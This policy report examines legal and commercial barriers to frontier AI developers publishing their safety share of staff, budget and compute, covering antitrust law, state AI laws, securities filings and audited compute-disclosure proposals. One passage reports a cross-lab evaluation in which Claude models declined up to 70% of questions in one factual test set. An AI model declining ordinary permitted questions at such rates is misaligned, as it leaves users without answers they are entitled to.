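Much of this evidence is second-hand, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the issue. A developer that does not want to cooperate can blame the law, which sounds better than admitting that it sees no benefit. Schnabel and Crane developed a legislative proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors of a bill now before Congress, but they acknowledge that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

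The most convincing evidence comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Schnabel and Crane report his testimony that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to spot attempts to copy their models. The members had not discussed how to counter the copying at all. Copying reduces these companies' technical lead, so they had a strong reason to talk, and antitrust law is unlikely to have been just an excuse.

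Lawyers also had a public warning from the Justice Department. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said the division wanted America to be an AI giant but also wanted to make sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Assefi said his team discussed the subject every day. He would not comment on the developers' work against copying, which had become public ten days earlier, except to say that the division monitors AI. The warning was fairly mild, since he was open to "creative solutions".

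### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

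Most of the alleged coordination took place in public. On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

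To win, the plaintiffs must show that the executives agreed with one another to do something, not just that they all agreed with an essay. The same-day replies give them somewhat more evidence than the telephone customers had in *Twombly*. But the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In early December, the case was less than three months old and there were no reports of a ruling, so these claims remained untested.

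The suit came six days after the executives' statements, and that speed may matter more to company lawyers than who wins. They could reasonably worry that any visible cooperation on safety will attract a claim. But a claim against a shared definition of safety work would be much weaker. Subscribers can argue that a slowdown gives them worse models for their money, but they would struggle to explain how a definition of safety work does the same.

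### Cooperation that went ahead

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as flattering users, helping with misuse and making things up. Each company ran its own tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. They published the results that August. OpenAI found, for example, that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one set of factual accuracy tests, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. The companies did this without a waiver, several months after the agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration.

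OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were cooperating again by April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that they had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In adversarial distillation, a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Schnabel and Crane describe Chinese labs doing this on an industrial scale. Meserole testified that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months.

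This report is consistent with Meserole's account of cautious members if those members share signs of copying without planning a joint response. The two differ legally because a company that learns what a suspicious account looks like can still decide for itself how to respond, while competitors that agreed to cut off the same customers or hold back the same models would be restricting supply together.

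Anthropic may have taken a larger legal risk with Project Glasswing, which gives a group of more than 40 companies, including its direct competitor Google, exclusive access to its Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh warns in the competition policy publication ProMarket that the group could violate the Sherman Act by sharing information among its members and shutting out everyone else. Anthropic set it up anyway, so its lawyers do not veto every arrangement that carries antitrust risk.

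The table compares the first two projects with a joint definition of safety effort, which nobody has yet negotiated.

| | Joint evaluation, 2025 | Exchange on copying, 2026 | Joint definition of safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company gains | Knowledge of faults in its own models | Protection of its technical lead | Little, unless its safety share is high |
| What rivals learn | How its released models behave | What suspicious accounts look like | How it classifies its research |
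| Who is likely to lose | A company whose models do badly | Outsiders who copy models | Members with low safety shares |
| Companies needed | Two | Several | Most frontier developers |

The companies sharing information about copying have a common opponent outside the group. Comparable safety shares would instead rank the members, so a company that expected to come last would have little reason to help write the definition. The joint evaluation could have embarrassed either participant, but it needed only two volunteers, and each could point to tests on which its models did well. A low safety share is harder to present favourably because it is a single number.

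Legal risk does not explain why the first two projects went ahead and the third did not. A meeting about definitions where nobody shares current resource figures is probably no riskier than an exchange of security information between the largest companies in the market. The clearer difference is that fighting copying protects a developer's business, while defining safety effort mainly helps outsiders judge the developer.

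### Publishing without an agreement

A developer can publish the share of its effort that goes to safety without an agreement, so competition law does not explain why most developers have kept that figure private. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit do not object to a company choosing restraint on its own, let alone to a company describing its own research.

OpenAI and Anthropic still published their loss curves, one in response to the other, within three months of the lawsuit. A lawyer worried about the appearance of coordination would have had more reason to object to that exchange than to a yearly safety share. Anthropic had published its 6% figure the day before the lawsuit, during a public argument about antitrust.

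Antitrust caution can therefore explain only the lack of a jointly negotiated definition, and even that only partly. Anthropic described its methods so that others could use them, and Dean and Larsen have proposed rules for counting compute. If OpenAI applied either set of rules to its own records, it would be following a public document, not making an agreement with Anthropic. The two companies could produce roughly comparable figures without contacting each other.

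The figures would be only roughly comparable because written rules leave some cases open, such as research that makes a model both safer and more useful. Meetings between companies would help settle such cases, but a cautious lawyer might well prevent those meetings.

Without a shared definition, developers also have less reason to publish alone, as the earlier example of four developers showed, but this indirect effect of antitrust caution is probably small. No developer is publicly known to have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter on safety reporting, although a request could be pending. Schnabel and Crane say that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security problem but hardly matters for an annual report. Singh notes that the department expedited several letters during the COVID-19 pandemic. A company that wanted a common standard and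 feared only antitrust law would probably have asked for a letter by now.

### Waivers, exemptions and guidance

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated safety discussions between developers "or at least" enabled them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation".

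Amodei and Altman disagree less than this suggests. Amodei wants competitors to slow down together, and that kind of agreement is the most likely to need legal protection. Altman was talking about starting work that would give people confidence in AI safety, some of which needs no agreement between companies. His view is the better guide to safety reporting, since OpenAI could publish the share of its effort that goes to safety whenever it liked. His view also makes it hard for OpenAI to blame antitrust law for not having published that figure.

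Like a business review letter, a waiver from the enforcement agencies alone would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits. Schnabel and Crane describe a similar problem in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC declared that antitrust should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain. In December 2015 Congress passed a law that expressly protected such sharing. Schnabel and Crane want a similar law for AI and consider guidance a good first step.

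They support the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that share information or help one another to address certain AI security risks, including by jointly delaying a model. A company relying on the law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay.

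Senators also tried a faster route through the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. By September Gold described it as something senators had "sought", which suggests that it was dropped during negotiations. No such exemption appears to have become law by early December.

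In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of experts who opposed an antitrust exemption. They had been asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their opposition is weak evidence about safety reporting. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might be able to address safety concerns under existing law, which is close to what a common standard would need. Another preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily, but that flexibility is less attractive to companies after the recent withdrawals.

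### The critics' case

Many critics of an exemption think the largest developers would use it to protect their position. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption and new regulations at the same time. He reasoned that regulations can keep new competitors out, and that an exemption would then let the established companies work together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

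The Trump administration was similarly hostile, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (A company's moat is anything that protects it from competition.) Law360 described the companies as seeking a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

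Singh's criticism of Project Glasswing shows how a safety project could favour large companies even if its members mean well. Google can use Mythos to secure its own products before smaller competitors get access to the model. The group includes CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, but no smaller security firms. Singh also worries that practices the group agrees on could become industry standards that keep other companies out.

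The same could happen with safety reporting if the largest developers wrote the rules. If the necessary records cost $2 million a year to keep, that would be trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing but a heavy burden for a startup that spends $20 million. Large companies might also choose a definition that suited their own research. These are good reasons to let smaller companies and outside researchers help write the standard, but not to keep a developer's existing safety figures private. Publishing a figure gives an established company no control over its rivals, and new competitors can read it too.

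### Whether the proposals would cover safety figures

The Schiff–Banks bill lists six kinds of risk: theft or weaponization of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with making weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons; serious threats to critical infrastructure; a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI; AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers; and vulnerability to unauthorised access. None of the six mentions staff, spending or computing power.

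Developers could argue that comparing how much they spend on oversight research helps prevent a loss of oversight. This argument is plausible for a technical discussion of which oversight methods work and how much compute they need, but weaker for a table of safety shares, whose main purpose is to let outsiders compare companies. The bill would require the companies to prove that addressing a listed risk was their exclusive purpose, so a careful lawyer would probably not rely on it for a reporting standard.

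Amodei's waiver could cover discussions of definitions if the government wrote it that way, but his phrase "certain kinds of safety conversations" leaves unclear whether they are included. Agency guidance could be more explicit, for instance by stating that competitors may define safety work together and send yearly figures to an aggregator. The International Center for Law & Economics' general proposal on data sharing, described earlier, comes closest to this, but such guidance would not prevent a private lawsuit.

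## Why no current law produces the figures

Confidentiality, fear of criticism and antitrust risk each give a developer a reason to keep its safety share private. The absence of a legal duty instead leaves a developer with little reason to produce a figure at all. Even a company with nothing to hide may never calculate its safety share, because nobody inside the company needs it.

Companies regularly publish unwelcome numbers when the law requires it. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had to disclose these results because it was about to sell shares to the public. No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require similar disclosure of safety effort, although rules in New York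 and the EU come fairly close.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft.

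None of the ten subjects is a safety headcount, budget or compute share. The nearest is "internal governance practices", under which a company could describe its safety teams without giving their size. Three other duties don't produce a resource figure either. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and tell it about serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

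SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If SB 53 required a safety share, a company that wanted to hide it would have to justify the redaction. Because the law doesn't require one, the company can leave the number out without any sign to readers that it is missing.

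The only resource SB 53 counts is the compute used to train a model, and only to decide which models and companies the law covers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of covered models and companies are still suitable. The review does not cover what companies report, so requiring them to report a safety figure would probably take another law.

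The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention safety staff, money or compute. It repeats SB 53's ten subjects and its redaction rule almost word for word, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

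However, the new office may be able to ask for the figures. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years, and include "all the information required by the office". The Act then lists some of this information: the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The office could argue that the general phrase lets it add a question about safety staff. A developer could reply that everything on the list is about the company's identity, and that lawmakers would have mentioned research budgets if they had wanted them. Both readings are plausible, and nobody can test them in court until the office asks for the figures.

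A figure in the disclosure statement might not become public, but it might be harder to hide than one in a framework. The Act's redaction rule covers documents that a developer publishes under the transparency section, and the disclosure statement is in a different section. The clause that exempts incident reports and risk assessments from New York's public records law does not mention the statement, so a developer would probably have to rely on that law's general protection for trade secrets. From 2028 the office must also write a yearly report, which may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, such as an average safety share, as long as this does not compromise trade secrets.

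### The EU code and the federal bill

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest in substance. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving appropriate resources to the people who manage the most serious risks. These resources include staff, money and computing power, the three inputs that make up safety effort.

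But the code does not set a minimum, explain how to count any of the three, or require a signatory to state the amount. If a company's managers decide that 50 people are enough for the risks its models pose, the company can say it has complied. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information first.

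The AI Act lets the European Commission request information from a developer to check compliance, and the Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Officials could ask how many people work on safety, but the answer would normally stay confidential, and asking one company would not make its answer comparable with those of others. Developers must record the compute they used to train each model and show it to the AI Office on request, but they don't have to do the same for the compute they used to study whether the model was safe.

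The United States has no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026, does not appear to have passed by early December, so it probably does not yet require developers to report anything.

### What a listed company has to disclose

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to disclose far more about their finances than either state's AI law requires, though they organise the information for investors. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense for the year, but not what the research was for.

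For financial years that start after 15 December 2026, a newer accounting rule will require listed companies to break down their main expense lines by type of cost, including employees' pay and depreciation. An outsider may then learn how much of a developer's research expense went on salaries, but the figure will not separate safety researchers' salaries from everyone else's.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to describe their workforce, including the number of employees and any measures that managers focus on in running the business, but only as far as this is material to understanding the business. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A developer can therefore leave out its safety headcount if its managers do not use that number to run the company, or if it thinks investors would not consider it important.

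One rule could in principle require a company to disclose its safety budget. A listed company must disclose, for each of its business segments, the significant expenses that it regularly reports to its top decision-maker, usually the chief executive. If the chief executive received a safety cost with every month's accounts and the amount was large enough, the company might have to publish it. A company could avoid this by never compiling the number, so the rule gives it a small additional reason not to track its safety spending.

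### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic is the best test of these rules because it has made safety part of its legal purpose, which would give its investors more reason than any other developer's to ask about safety spending. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI.

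Anthropic's filing gives a single amount for compute and infrastructure. It was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent more than in the previous six months. The expense covers more than serving customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

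| Figure from the filing | Amount | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, third quarter | $9.863 billion | How much went to research, and how much of that to safety |
| Compute rented at short notice, third quarter | $5.0 billion | What kinds of work ran on it |
| Future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute | $895.4 billion | How Anthropic plans to divide the capacity |

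Anthropic estimated that safety took 6% of its research compute in one week of this quarter. If that share held for the whole quarter, and research took between 30% and 70% of the compute expense, safety compute cost between about $180 million and $410 million. An investor could hardly narrow that range, even after reading the filing carefully.

Even this range assumes that every chip-hour cost the same, but prices varied. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. Suppose it costs twice as much per chip-hour, and safety uses 5% of all chip-hours. Safety would then account for 3.7% of the compute expense if it used only the cheaper chips, and 7.5% if it used only the more expensive ones. A standard based on money would need a rule for which price applies to whom.

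The filing contains little more about staff. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months was about $35 billion, so it must have had a little over 5,000 employees. That total could be used to calculate the share of employees who work on safety, but these figures don't show how many do.

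The figures that EconoTimes and Sacra took from the filing do not include a safety expense. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines closely what the filing said about risk, lists ten main takeaways. One is that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, but none gives an amount for those costs. In November, Anthropic updated the filing's discussion of safety with a qualitative warning to investors that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

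By contrast, Anthropic disclosed the $2.0 billion of charges that resulted from its donation matching program in the third quarter. The charges helped to turn a profit into a loss, so investors needed the figure to understand the results. A safety expense of $180 million to $410 million would have been 1% to 2.4% of the quarter's revenue. It could also have been up to about 70% of the operating loss, so a shareholder could argue that it mattered. But if it grew in line with the rest of the business, it would not explain much of the change in results.

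Press reports have sometimes revealed more about compute than official documents have. Epoch AI used them to separate Anthropic's research compute from its other compute, but could not separate the cost of staff. It has staff costs for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but no safety category for any of the three companies. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of the prospectus gave a single total of $7.33 billion for the company's computing and infrastructure costs in 2025.

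Anthropic's legal form may eventually lead it to produce something closer to a safety figure. Delaware law requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to send their stockholders a statement at least every two years on how well they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must include objective facts, measured against standards the board has chosen. Anthropic's board could choose the safety share as one of those standards, or it could choose the number of models tested before release, which would be easier to count and less likely to reflect badly on the company. OpenAI's main business is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its board could choose different standards.

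Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reveals even less because it is so much larger than its AI laboratory. Its annual report for 2024 gave research and development expenses of $49.3 billion and a workforce of 183,323. Alphabet groups the cost of developing its general AI models with various corporate costs under "Alphabet-level activities", so readers cannot isolate the laboratory's budget. If Google DeepMind had 100 safety researchers, they would be about one in 1,800 of Alphabet's employees, and few investors would consider the number material.

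### Why lawmakers chose documents and incident reports

Neither California nor New York appears to have explained why its law leaves out resource figures, so the reasons have to be inferred from what the lawmakers wrote and from how similar rules developed.

One likely reason is that inputs, such as a safety budget, do not prove safety. SB 53 mostly concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out the law, describes the law's purpose as producing more evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Test results and incident reports provide evidence about risks more directly than budgets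 do.

This reason is only partly convincing, because an official could use a headcount to check a company's claims. If a company's framework promises thorough tests of every model before release and the company has four people to run them, the official has reason to doubt the promise. The EU code lists staff, money and compute, so its drafters evidently thought inputs mattered. European lawmakers had gone further for social media. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by language. A platform with many moderators can still be full of abuse, but the number helps show whether the company is making an effort.

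Unsettled definitions are probably a better explanation. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's findings are nearly identical. Read literally, both support a common standard. Yet both laws let each developer decide how capable a model must be before it is dangerous. Lawmakers who were not ready to standardise that threshold, the central judgment in a safety framework, were unlikely to try to settle whether a misuse classifier counts as safety research.

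The SEC gave a similar reason in 2020, when it wrote its current rule on how companies describe their workforces. Some investors wanted a fixed list of measures, such as staff turnover and spending on training. The SEC required companies to report their number of employees but did not prescribe the other measures, because it said useful measures differ between industries and change over time. This supports the point about definitions, but it also shows that a regulator can require the simplest count and leave the harder ones for later.

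The evidence that companies' objections kept the figures out is weaker. Lawmakers took confidentiality seriously, since both states allow redactions for trade secrets and keep incident reports out of public records. But California's legislature also stated in its findings that greater transparency can advance competition, which it would be unlikely to say if the case for secrecy had persuaded it. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. They had little reason to spare developers embarrassment, yet the bill still required no resource figure. There is no public sign that any company fought a clause requiring one, or that any draft included such a clause. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before it became law.

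A simpler explanation is that lawmakers made an existing practice mandatory. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting was uneven. It could therefore require something that several companies already knew how to do. In September 2025 it had no comparable practice to copy for safety effort, because Anthropic did not publish its 6% figure until almost a year later.

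## What a legal mandate could overcome

A mandate would require every frontier developer to report the same safety figures, to the public or to an authority. Anthropic has shown that a developer can produce such a figure, which gives lawmakers a practice to copy. Dean and Larsen expect a later law to be quicker to write and more workable if companies first build and test a reporting process voluntarily.

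### What a mandate does to each barrier

A mandate would help most with the fear of reporting first. In the earlier example, four developers had safety shares of 12, 8, 6 and 2, and the public assumed each was at 7 while none of them reported. If all four have to report on the same day, none of them faces press coverage alone, and readers can see that 6 is close to average. The public's estimate rises by 5 points for the company at 12 and by 1 for the company at 8, and it falls by 1 for the company at 6 and by 5 for the company at 2. The mandate removes the penalty for reporting first, but the company at 2 would still be embarrassed by coming last, so it has a good reason to lobby against the law.

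The penalty for disobeying also has to be large enough to matter. California's SB 53 caps its fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $4.5 million an hour on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would equal about 13 minutes of that spending. Openly breaking the law would probably bring a company worse publicity than reporting a low safety share, but a company that found a technical excuse for missing the deadline might avoid both kinds of bad publicity.

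A mandate also removes the need for competitors to agree with each other, since each company deals only with the authority. The companies can even lobby for the law together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had jointly campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to persuade lawmakers, even if the aim is to damage a competitor. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials, and lawyers call the result the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. Under this doctrine, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could jointly write a definition of safety work and propose it to Congress.

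At least one developer's chief executive wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Compute reporting is not one of the five, but officials would struggle to enforce the speed limits without knowing how much compute goes to capabilities research.

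The doctrine protects companies' request to government but not everything they do while preparing it. If their staff exchanged next quarter's chip plans at a drafting meeting, a court could treat that exchange separately. In *Allied Tube*, steel conduit makers who had packed a standards meeting argued that the doctrine protected them because many states and cities routinely turned the electrical code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because a private body wrote the code. So if developers drafted a definition for Congress and then agreed to adopt it themselves without waiting for a vote, the doctrine would cover only the draft. The agreement would fall under the ordinary antitrust rules, which are fairly lenient toward shared definitions.

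A mandate could be designed to address some confidentiality concerns. An authority could receive the chip counts, job logs and team lists in confidence and publish only a rounded ratio for each company. It could also require every company to use the same total, so that none reveals more than it intends.

A legislature or an agency it directs could write a definition of safety work that binds every company, but a mandate would not ensure that the definition is good. Requiring companies to report several figures instead of a single safety share could reduce the damage from a bad definition. The invented company from the start of the report had a safety share anywhere from 5% to 12.5%, depending on the definition. If it had to publish its compute for capabilities research, safety research, classifiers and customers separately, readers could calculate all four versions of the share and compare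 the company with rivals on whichever they preferred. However, competitors would see how it split compute between research and customers, and research with mixed purposes would still need its own line and a rule for what goes in it.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal, step by step

Dean and Larsen published the most detailed current design, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, in November 2026. They designed it for a slowdown of AI development, so its main figure is the share of compute used for capabilities research, not safety.

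Each company starts by logging every job on its chips. The log links each research job to the AI agent that started it, if any, and to any further jobs and agents that the job launched. One agent can start dozens of experiments overnight, and an auditor who finds a suspicious one needs these links to trace it back to whoever wanted it. For each customer request, the company logs the account, the model, the amount of text and whether it later trains on the exchange. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain the customer's data. The log links each monitoring job to the work it monitors.

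The company then converts its chip-hours to one unit and sorts the jobs. Capabilities research includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the generation or filtering of data, the training of stronger models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. A project that makes models both safer and stronger still counts in full. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result, along with a version in which the company has moved most of its capabilities compute elsewhere:

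| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their headline figure for capabilities, which combines the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. The third row, which is the closest to safety research, rises from 4% to 11% of all compute. As a share of research compute, it rises from about 6% to 37%, mostly because capabilities research falls. That would take this company from roughly where Anthropic was in July to above the one-third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, though they were talking about budgets.

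Every two weeks the company would publish its compute split, along with its methods, the discrepancies its auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. At first these reports would be part of the company's SB 53 safety framework. The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and a false compute split might well count as one. But only the state's attorney general can sue, and the $1 million cap on penalties applies.

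Dean and Larsen would then have developers report the figures in financial filings or under a regulation with serious penalties. The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its quarterly and annual reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A developer that has not sold shares to the public may file no such reports, so a mandate based on securities law alone would miss it.

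The authors also propose a cap on capabilities compute, and roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI abilities driven by AI improving itself) by a year. A reporting law could pass without the cap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) treats the disclosures as a first step that would make many later policies possible.

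### Errors, loopholes and the audit

Dean and Larsen published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error at around 6% even then.

Whether a 6% error matters for the safety figure depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all compute, an auditor could still easily distinguish a company that uses 66% of its compute for capabilities from one that uses 20%. But the error would be larger than the 4% for safety research, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. If the error is instead 6% of each figure, the true safety share is between 3.8% and 4.2%, which is precise enough. A mandate aimed at the safety share should therefore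 require a separate error estimate for that figure.

Two of the loopholes that most concern Dean and Larsen don't require anyone to lie outright. One is misclassification, in which staff gradually describe more and more capabilities research as something else. The other is external compute, in which research moves to chips that are not in the company's log. For example, a developer that uses 60 chips for safety research and 640 for capabilities research has a safety share of 8.6%. If it pays a contractor to do 240 chips' worth of the capabilities research, its reported share rises to 13% with no extra safety work. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny such practices, so that a company that used them would have made a false statement. They also mention that staff could conspire without the knowledge of the company's leaders.

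Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible compute is split as the company claims and that no compute is hidden. Outside estimates help only a little with hidden compute, because Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's total is so wide that a company of that size could leave 100,000 chips out of its log and its total would still look plausible. An auditor would need the company's cloud contracts and electricity bills.

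Audits are needed for much more than compute. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. California may not be ready to provide them, since Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the state needs a stronger system for assessing AI companies. If a mandate took effect before there were competent auditors, developers would report figures in a common format, but nobody would have checked those figures properly.

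Lifland also thinks publication matters less than verification. This is right for limiting AI development, because an authority can enforce a limit using private records. It is less true of a safety share, which is useful mainly because it lets the public compare companies. But an authority could serve both purposes by holding the verified records and publishing a rounded share based on them.

### Disclosure to investors

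An earlier proposal would rely on investors instead of regulators. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures would let insurers, auditors, customers and investors price AI risk. The disclosures they want to standardise include compute allocation, which companies would report to investors every quarter.

Quarterly reports would reveal less about training runs than fortnightly ones. In the earlier example, a two-week training run lowered the safety share from 6% to 3%. A quarterly report would show 5.2%, which could have many explanations. Quarterly figures would also fit listed companies' existing reporting calendar. But an official trying to enforce a slowdown would find three months a long time to wait between reports.

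The larger difference is in who acts on the numbers. Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor values a risky project with a formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × variability of the return)

Suppose a developer expects to earn $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $8 billion, and investors have a risk aversion of 0.5, meaning they subtract half the standard deviation from expected earnings. The risk-adjusted value is $6 billion. If a disclosure persuades investors that the company's safety work reduces the standard deviation to $6 billion, the value rises to $7 billion, and the company has a reason both to do the work and to report it.

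However, the expected return in the formula is the investor's own. As Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. If the safety work in the example cost $1.5 billion, the value would fall to $5.5 billion, and investors would prefer the company to skip it, however many other people it protected. Disclosure to investors alone could therefore push the safety share down. Insurance or legal liability would help by making the company pay for more of the harm it causes.

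Gan calculates from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. The accounts do not show how much of that share went to safety, so a mandate would have to require labs to disclose it.

### Trade secrets as property

A developer that objected to a mandate could argue that the government was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that such property can include trade secrets.

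Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides in order to sell them, and objected when the agency wanted to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, and breaking it could be a taking. After 1978 the law set out what the agency could do with the data, so Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted knowing those terms. The Court did not stop the disclosures even for the earlier data, because Monsanto could sue for compensation.

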